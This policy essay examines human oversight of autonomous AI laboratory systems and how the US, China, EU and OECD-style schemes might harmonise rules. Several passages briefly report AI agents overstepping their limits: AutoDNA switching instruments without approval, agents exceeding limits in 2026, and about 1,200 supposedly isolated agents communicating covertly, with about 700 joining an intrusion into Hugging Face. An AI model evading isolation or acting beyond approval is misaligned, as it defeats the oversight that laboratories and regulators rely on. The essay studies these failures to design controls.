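Researchers disagree about how much of this checking people should do, and some doubt that science should use autonomous systems at all. Tobias and Wahab, in their review of self-driving laboratories, take the strictest view of approval. They want people who understand the experiment to review and approve all plans and code before it runs. Nobody, including the AI system, should be able to change the plans or code after approval, and a supervisor must be able to pause or end the experiment. To make the review manageable, they ask developers to provide visual symbols and short summaries in plain language.

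This rule makes it clear who is responsible, and it suits cloud laboratories, where no knowledgeable person may be near the robots. It would also have stopped AutoDNA from switching instruments without approval. But at several thousand experiments a month, reviewers would probably read only the summaries, and the evidence on human attention suggests they would soon read those badly. The rule is practical for high-risk work, because there should be much less of it.

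Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford and co-founder of LabOS and MedOS, would leave much more to AI. Cong told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that people should set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiment. Cong compares this to driverless cars, which crash less often per mile than human drivers, and wants to "elevate humans to setting destinations". The AI's instructions would require human approval for any action not in the protocol.

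Cong's division of labour makes sense for routine work and is close to approving a whole campaign. The comparison with cars is less convincing, because crashes are obvious and counted, while a false result or a dangerous by-product may go unnoticed. A written instruction is also a weak safeguard by itself. Cong acknowledges that AI agents exceeded their limits in the summer of 2026, which is a good reason to have separate software block any step that isn't in the protocol.

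Cong considers the risk of an AI system making a virus by itself relatively low, because the system would still need human help to manufacture and release one. That may be true today, but each new automated laboratory reduces the help the system would need.

In Newsday, Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor at Northwestern University, questions whether science needs autonomous AI. Hosseini argues that claims about lower costs often leave out the expense of supervising the systems, verifying their results and redoing faulty work. Hosseini also argues that more research output won't solve a problem like climate change, because people already know enough to act and the obstacle is policy. Hosseini would put "AI in the loop" to check and strengthen work by humans, instead of putting humans in the loop to check machines.

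The experiments with planted errors give this idea some support, since AI reviewers already catch many mistakes and people struggle to catch those made by AI agents. If people did the research, they would also set its pace, so unchecked experiments would not pile up in the same way. But autonomous systems have produced some useful results, including GPT-5's cheaper recipe for making protein, and Hosseini's objection to cost claims would not apply to every project. Laboratories are also already using these systems, so regulators need rules for them even if Hosseini is right that science could do without them.

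*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes experiments to find out which rules work. Researchers would give groups of AI agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. For example, agents in one group might have to review other agents' papers before submitting their own, while agents in another could choose whether to review. The researchers would measure how many errors each group corrected and, separately, whether its agents kept to the objectives that people had set.

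Törnberg proposes seven principles to test, on matters such as shared obligations, appeals against decisions, and correction of published errors. One is that reviewers should be independent of each other. To avoid shared blind spots, Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each reviewer's opinion before they see the others'. People would still set research priorities and decide which risks are acceptable, because an experiment can show whether agents stick to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

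MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, applies some of these ideas. It has machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions. Törnberg designed and runs the journal, and so has a stake in the approach. Törnberg has not yet reported results from the proposed experiments.

The July attack is a good argument for testing agents in groups as well as individually. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown how they would behave together.

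Laboratories could also test how quickly human reviewers tire, which experiments on agents alone can't measure. A laboratory could randomly assign its reviewers to read either every plan or only flagged plans plus a random sample, and plant the same number of hazards in each group's queue. After a few months, it would know which group had caught more of the hazards and how many hours each had spent.

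## Why the rules differ and what harmonisation would require

Better ways of reviewing experiments would help any laboratory with an AI scientist, but whether a laboratory must use them depends on where it is. The United States, China and the European Union check different parts of the research at different times.

| What the rules cover | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
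| Model | Before release, by federal agencies. Voluntary, apart from export controls | Before a public launch, by official registration. Binding for generative AI services | From market release, by the AI Office. Binding |
| Product | Before sale, by the regulator for that kind of product, such as a medical device. Binding | As in the United States | As in the United States, with extra AI Act duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
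| Project | Before work starts, by a biosafety committee and the funder. Binding with federal money | Before work starts, by an ethics committee and sometimes outside experts. Binding whoever pays | Before the riskier work on modified microbes starts, by a national authority. Binding whoever pays |
| Material | At the DNA order, by the supplier. Binding with federal life-science money, in stages until October 2027. Everyone must register listed pathogens | Before work with dangerous microbes, by health or agriculture departments. Binding. No rule on DNA orders | Before the first use of dangerous organisms, by notice to a national authority. Binding. A rule on DNA orders is only a proposal |
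| Publication | After publication, by journals and institutions. Misconduct rules bind federally funded work | After publication, by journals, institutions and ministries. Misconduct rules bind | By journals and funders, on their own terms. The AI Act may apply to a system released with a paper |

The American rules depend most on who pays for the work, while the Chinese rules depend most on the plan an organisation submits. The EU regulates models and products through the AI Act, and risky biology through much older laws. The privately funded company in the earlier virus example could start work in the United States without anyone approving the experiment, but in China or the EU it would probably need official permission.

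### Where the differences come from

The rules differ partly because legal traditions differ. The AI Act grew out of the EU's product-safety laws, which let goods move freely among 27 countries once they meet common requirements. Its duties therefore mostly begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service, a test that is awkward to apply to a laboratory tool that nobody sells. Chinese regulators more often require an organisation to submit a plan and wait for an answer. In the United States, Congress has passed few general laws on research, so presidents have relied mainly on grant conditions and export controls, which they can change themselves.

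Protection of research freedom affects the rules most clearly in Europe. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and Recital 25 of the AI Act cites respect for the freedom of science as a reason for the research exemption. American courts protect what scientists publish much more firmly than what they do in the laboratory, so a government there that wants to limit dangerous virology will find it easier to restrict work with the virus than publication of the results.

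Governments also tend to give new problems to existing bodies. American universities have had biosafety committees since the 1970s, when the NIH began to require them for work with recombinant DNA, and later policies gave them more to review. National authorities in the EU have approved risky work with modified microbes since the 1990s. Neither the committees nor the authorities were set up to examine software. In China, a scientist's announcement in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies led to tighter ethics rules. That helps to explain why the Chinese list for expert review covers both embryos and autonomous systems.

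Funding determines what a government can do quickly. The US government funds so much academic biology that a change in its grant terms reaches most universities. In the EU, national governments fund most public research, so the Commission's grants reach fewer laboratories and the Commission has more reason to legislate.

Economic and military competition makes these differences harder to change. The American and Chinese governments both want faster AI research, and each worries about what the other will do with it. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Any common rule would probably exclude military laboratories too, even though rival governments worry about those most.

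Governments chose some of these differences deliberately and will defend them, while others are closer to accidents. No constitutional tradition requires DNA screening to start at 50 bases in one country and 200 in another, or prevents one laboratory's software from reading another's logs. Negotiators would do better to start with differences of this second kind.

### One experiment in four countries

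Suppose a researcher in Dublin wants to alter a harmless virus, one that doctors use to carry genes into patients, so that it enters lung cells more easily. An American AI model designs the change. A Chinese company makes the DNA, and a cloud laboratory in Britain builds and tests the virus.

| Step | Rules that apply | What no general rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher in Dublin sets the goal | The university's and funder's conditions, and the EU's non-binding guidelines on AI in research | Irish approval for work on modified organisms, because the organism is never in Ireland |
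| The American model designs the virus | The AI Act's duties on the model's provider, and American export controls | A check of this particular design |
| The Chinese company makes the DNA | Chinese export controls, if the sequence comes from a listed pathogen | Screening of the order |
| The British laboratory runs the experiment | British law on modified organisms and workers' safety | A check on who or what designed the experiment |
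| The researcher publishes the result | The journal's conditions | Release of the model's logs |

The British laboratory has the heaviest duties because it has to assess the risk of the organism it makes, but it sees only the protocol. The model's provider has the conversation that produced the design, the Chinese company has the sequence, and the researcher knows the purpose. No rule requires anyone to combine these four pieces of information, and the virus might look harmless to each party. If a worker fell ill, the laboratory would report it to the British safety regulator, which might never learn that a model had suggested the change.

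Rules can also conflict. If some of the money came from the NIH, the researcher would presumably have to use a DNA supplier that meets the new American standards, and that supplier would have to report flagged orders to the authorities. But China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official permission. A Chinese supplier that flagged this order could be unable to satisfy both governments.

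A second conflict is between privacy law and the audit trail. If the design drew on Irish patients' genetic data, EU privacy law would limit where that data could go and how long anyone could keep it, so the American provider might have no right to store records that an investigator would later need. If the US government repeated its export controls of June 2026, the researcher could also lose access to the model, regardless of what Irish or British officials had approved.

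The laboratory could fix much of this by contract, requiring a named person, a statement of purpose, the design record and proof that someone screened the DNA before its robots start. But a careful laboratory might lose customers to one in another country that requires less.

### Four kinds of harmonisation

People use "harmonisation" for several arrangements that demand very different amounts of agreement:

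- Identical rules have the same text in every country, as EU regulations do in all 27 member states.
- Common minimum standards set a floor, and any country may ask for more.
- Mutual recognition means that one country accepts a check made in another, even if their rules differ in other ways.
- Shared technical formats let people and machines in one country read records from another, without any agreement on what to allow.

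In the case of the Chinese DNA order, identical rules would mean that all four countries used the same screening list, the same minimum sequence length and the same penalties. A minimum standard might require every country to screen sequences of 50 bases or more, while letting Britain add more pathogens to the list. Mutual recognition would let the British laboratory rely on the Chinese company's check. A shared format would only give the certificate the same fields everywhere, so that the laboratory's software could read it.

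Formats are the easiest to agree on. At the UN's meeting on AI in July 2026, a speaker from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, argued that interoperability is "not about creating a single governance model or lowering standards" (United Nations transcript). DNA suppliers already have something like this. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes an open-source screening tool from the biosecurity organisation IBBIS that spans more than fifty regulatory frameworks. A supplier can therefore use one tool in many countries before those countries agree on common rules.

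King wants shared standards for laboratories as well. They would cover what each instrument can do, units and measurement uncertainty, the identity of samples, who may give a command, and safety limits. He fears a "Balkanisation" into proprietary systems that cannot work together. He also points out that an instruction has to keep its scientific meaning on different equipment, which translating commands doesn't ensure by itself. For example, robots in Dublin and Boston could carry out "shake gently" differently.

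Mutual recognition saves more work than a shared format, but it requires a government to trust inspectors it doesn't employ. Governments have done this before for laboratory tests of chemical safety.

### How Mutual Acceptance of Data works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system. It covers safety tests on industrial chemicals, pesticides, medicines, cosmetics and similar products, but not trials on people. The OECD (2015) traces its quality rules to the 1970s, when some governments discovered that testing laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies. Governments also wanted to spare companies from repeating the same test, often on animals, for each country where they sold a chemical.

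The quality rules, called the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), cover how a laboratory plans, performs, monitors, records and reports a study. The laboratory needs written procedures, suitable equipment, staff who check quality, and an archive of raw data that lets an inspector trace a result long after the study ends.

A study has to meet three conditions before other countries must accept it, as the OECD sets out:

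1. The laboratory followed the OECD's published test methods and GLP.
2. A national inspection programme has inspected the laboratory.
3. That programme has itself passed an evaluation by the OECD.

The system depends on the third condition. National inspectors visit laboratories periodically and audit studies at random. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries watch them carry out a whole inspection, including the audits. The visitors report to a working group of the heads of the national programmes. Governments trust a foreign laboratory because inspectors from outside its country have watched its national inspectors at work.

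Acceptance means only that a government can't ask a company to repeat a study. The government can still interpret the results differently, ask for further tests, or ban the product. It gives up very little control, which must have made the agreement easier to sign.

Adding countries to the arrangement also takes little extra work. If each pair of 45 countries made a separate deal, they would need 990 agreements. With one shared system and an evaluation of each country every ten years, they need four or five visits a year.

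The OECD took much longer to build its system for Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) than to agree on the principle. Its council decided in 1981 that members must accept each other's data, but did not settle how governments should monitor laboratories until 1989. It opened the system to other countries in 1997. These decisions bind all members, as a British inspector explains in MHRA's *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019). Britain had written good laboratory practice into its own law. Because it takes part in MAD in its own right, leaving the EU did not affect other members' duty to accept its data.

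A country outside the OECD that wants to join first agrees to accept the other participants' data, although they don't yet have to accept its data. It then sets up an inspection programme, sends people to training courses and observes evaluations abroad. Once the programme passes evaluation, the others must accept its data too. According to the OECD, Argentina (for some kinds of product only), Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand had reached this stage by 2021, but China had not.

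The OECD now estimates the savings for governments and industry at about €309 million a year. Although this is the OECD's own figure, it is easy to believe that companies want to avoid duplicate tests.

### What MAD can and cannot teach

Several parts of MAD would suit AI scientists. GLP governs the process of a study, not its scientific method, so the OECD argued in 2015 that the 1997 principles still covered kinds of test nobody had foreseen. An inspector could apply the same approach to a robot's logs. When a study takes place at several sites, GLP treats the study director's site and all the test sites as one facility. If negotiators borrowed that idea, the researcher in Dublin and the laboratory in Britain would count as one operation, with a named person in charge.

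The comparison with chemical testing fails because two laboratories can use the same published method to test whether a chemical irritates skin, whereas an AI scientist may change its method after every round of experiments. Inspectors could check that it stayed within approved limits, but not that it followed a standard method.

Misplaced trust also has different consequences. MAD concerns data from finished studies, so a government that doubts the data can ask for further tests. If a government instead recognised another country's approval of a dangerous pathogen experiment, and the foreign committee had made a mistake, the pathogen could cross the border before anyone reviewed the decision.

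Good records wouldn't guarantee a correct result either. The A-Lab's team kept its X-ray patterns and could re-analyse them years later, as Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) would require, but it had still misread them at first. That is a good reason for the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system to leave interpretation to each government. An evaluation every ten years would also be far too infrequent for a laboratory whose model might change overnight.

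Finally, chemical companies need governments to accept their data before they can sell their products. Most of an AI scientist's results never go to a regulator, so its owner gains nothing from having those results accepted abroad.

Mutual recognition would therefore work best for narrow, repeatable checks. Governments could begin with tests of whether DNA suppliers catch dangerous orders. If Britain and China used the same mock orders and watched each other run the tests, each could accept the other's results while keeping its own rules on who may receive the DNA. They could then recognise each other's inspections of cloud laboratories' records. Approval of high-risk experiments should stay with the country where the robots are.

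### What countries would have to agree on

King names five matters that need international coordination: synthesis screening, standards for dual-use research, incident reports, ways of evaluating AI scientists, and rules for the most autonomous ones. An agreement covering all five would have to settle at least seven practical points.

| Matter | What countries would have to settle | Where the work stands |
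|---|---|---|
| Definitions and autonomy levels | One scale, scored from a record of what people did | The OECD defines an AI system, but researchers' autonomy scales conflict |
| Unit of regulation | Whether to assess the model or the whole system | King's proposal; existing laws mostly cover the parts |
| Incident reports | What to report, to whom and how soon | An OECD framework that countries may use |
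| Evaluation methods | Common tests of hazardous abilities and of safeguards | Methods still immature, according to the UN's scientific panel |
| Audit-trail formats | Which events to record and who keeps the log | GLP is a model for records, but not for AI agents |
| Liability | Who pays when several parties contributed to the harm | National law and private contracts |
| Verification | How one country can check that another complies | Under negotiation in Geneva |

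The choice of unit to assess affects most of the other choices. If regulators assess the whole system, as King proposes, somebody has to gather evidence from companies in several countries. The simplest arrangement would be to make one organisation, probably the laboratory, responsible for a safety case covering the whole chain, and to require the other organisations to supply their part of it.

King's approach to accountability would also help with liability. He assigns responsibility according to who controlled the action, who knew or could have foreseen the risk, who could have prevented the harm and who had a formal duty. In the Dublin example, a model provider that had hidden a known fault would bear more of the blame than a laboratory that could not have detected it. Courts in four countries might still weigh these factors differently, so the parties should specify in their contracts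 which country's law applies.

One of the two United Nations bodies that deal with AI in general is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel (2026) found dozens of governance instruments in use, but described them as fragmented and said they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It called the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". The panel can supply shared evidence on evaluation methods, but its mandate does not include recommending policy.

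The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss that evidence. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The chairs saw growing agreement that no government can govern AI alone and that different approaches should be interoperable (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists their four points), but that is still far from agreeing on a log format.

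The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be harder because its chairs must get governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance, according to New York University's Center on International Cooperation (2026) in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*. Governments still disagree about what such governance should cover and which institutions should carry it out. The centre's earlier *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate separately, including one on a common approach to evaluating frontier models. An annex on automated laboratories would fit that design.

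The OECD has done the most practical work on definitions and incidents. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, and in 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Incident sharing also came up at a 2026 summit that involved France and partner countries such as India and Kenya, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. None of this yet requires cloud laboratories to report near misses to anyone abroad.

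In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. It sets out values such as fairness and human oversight but doesn't bind member states. It could support an argument that countries should share the benefits of automated research, but an inspector couldn't use it to decide whether a log is complete.

### Verification and the Biological Weapons Convention

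The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only binding global treaty that covers the worst use of an AI scientist, the development of biological weapons. It bans these weapons whatever their origin or method of production, so the ban applies to weapons designed by software. But the treaty has no inspectors. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen it began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001.

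A working group has been trying again since 2022, and its last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives a daily account of the previous session, in August. By the end of that month, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. But the group works by consensus, and no paragraph is final until everyone accepts the whole document. An Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

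The most relevant parts of the draft would create a scientific advisory body and continue talks on compliance and verification. The advisory body would have a review group open to every member state and a smaller committee to write reports. It would be the natural place to consider automated laboratories, and the working group's chair opened the August session by mentioning viruses designed with AI. On compliance and verification, the United States questioned language about making any arrangement legally binding, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members.

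Researchers are working on what inspectors could look for. UNIDIR describes a Hamburg project that uses AI to detect when a factory has replaced its usual bacterial strain, while protecting confidential details of the process. Cloud laboratories would need similar protection, because customers don't want foreign officials reading their protocols. If software could confirm that a log contained no prohibited step without revealing its contents, governments might accept inspections they would now refuse. The Hamburg work is at an early stage, and nobody has shown that it would catch a state trying to cheat.

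### The case against harmonisation

One objection is that countries agree only on the weakest rule that all of them will accept. A small example is the disagreement in the August talks over the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists that Chinese and American universities helped to draft. An earlier text would have endorsed the guidelines. China said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", Iran preferred "take note", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence. If diplomats can't agree on how to mention a voluntary code, they look unlikely to agree on a strict binding rule for AI scientists.

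Some agreements can work without everyone joining, though. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours coalitions of governments, researchers, civil society and AI companies that develop practical standards for one shared problem. Its examples include watermarks and deepfake detection, but the method would suit DNA screening at least as well. A minimum standard also lets countries keep stricter rules, as long as the agreement says so.

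Others worry about fixing standards too early. A rule written in 2023 around chemistry assistants would not have covered a system that schedules its own robots, and an international text takes years to amend. This is a good reason to leave model names, test scores and levels of autonomy out of a treaty and put them in annexes that experts can update. Waiting is also risky. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a dilemma in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but may get it too late.

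Harmonisation could also prevent regulators from finding out which approach works best. China reviews project plans, the EU classifies organisms, and the United States is starting to test DNA screeners independently. These approaches can't yet be compared, because the three don't count accidents, refusals or missed hazards in the same way. Common incident reports and tests would make the comparison possible while leaving the rules different.

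National advantage is the hardest objection to answer. A country with light rules may attract laboratories, and one with the best models may prefer to decide for itself who can use them. The convention's members have argued for decades about a similar problem, in which exporters want to decide alone whether to sell sensitive technology and importers want to challenge refusals. MAD shows that commercial rivals can cooperate when it saves all of them money. It is weaker evidence about military rivals, who may value secrecy more than any saving.

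The United States and China are rivals, but an escaped pathogen would threaten both, so both have something to gain from preventing accidents. They could share safety reports and screening tests without revealing what their best laboratories are working on. A common licence for AI scientists would require much more trust than they have now.

### Countries with few resources

Most of these proposals depend on governments having experts available. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, can't assess the most capable models on their own. Smaller delegations had trouble even following the August talks in Geneva, where up to five groups met at the same time and some countries had sent only one person.

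In *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026) examined what this convergence means for biosecurity in Africa. They compared the laws, strategies and standards of continental bodies and of countries that have written AI or biosafety policies. They chose documents for their relevance and did not observe inspections, so the study is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of what happens in laboratories.

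The gaps found in the study mean that a ministry could follow all the standards, strategies and laws described here and still have nobody responsible for an AI scientist. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, bases its certification on physical containment and laboratory safety, with no training level for auditing software that designs organisms. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine audits diagnostic and physical laboratories but not work done through the cloud. National AI strategies in Nigeria, Kenya and elsewhere treat AI as a digital technology for economic growth and barely consider biology. Data protection laws cover personal information, and none of those in the study explicitly treats biological sequences as a different kind of data.

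Dependence on foreign infrastructure makes this worse. If a laboratory in Gaborone rents an American model and a European cloud laboratory, Botswana's regulators can inspect neither and have little influence over the standards the providers follow.

Masisi and colleagues want existing biosafety and research committees, rather than a new regulator, to add AI to their reviews, with stricter checks for riskier work, training for key staff and a basic expectation of DNA screening. They suggest that the African Union and Africa CDC provide model policies, shared templates for incident reports and common expectations for screening across member states. This is realistic because committees can add questions about AI to their forms long before they can hire computational biologists, but the questions will achieve little until someone on each committee can judge the answers.

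Such countries can benefit from a scheme like MAD, but they may have to wait. Under MAD, Brazil, India and South Africa built inspection programmes that richer countries now have to trust. Newcomers received training, but they had to accept foreign data before anyone accepted theirs. In a similar scheme for automated laboratories, a poor country could spend years admitting foreign companies' results while its own laboratories gained nothing.

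A shared inspectorate would spread the cost, since a few trained people could visit laboratories in many countries. MAD's rules would not allow it in that form, because OECD terms let members refuse data from a laboratory in a country outside the system, even if inspectors from a member country have approved the laboratory. Negotiators who want African laboratories to take part would have to write regional inspection into the agreement from the start.
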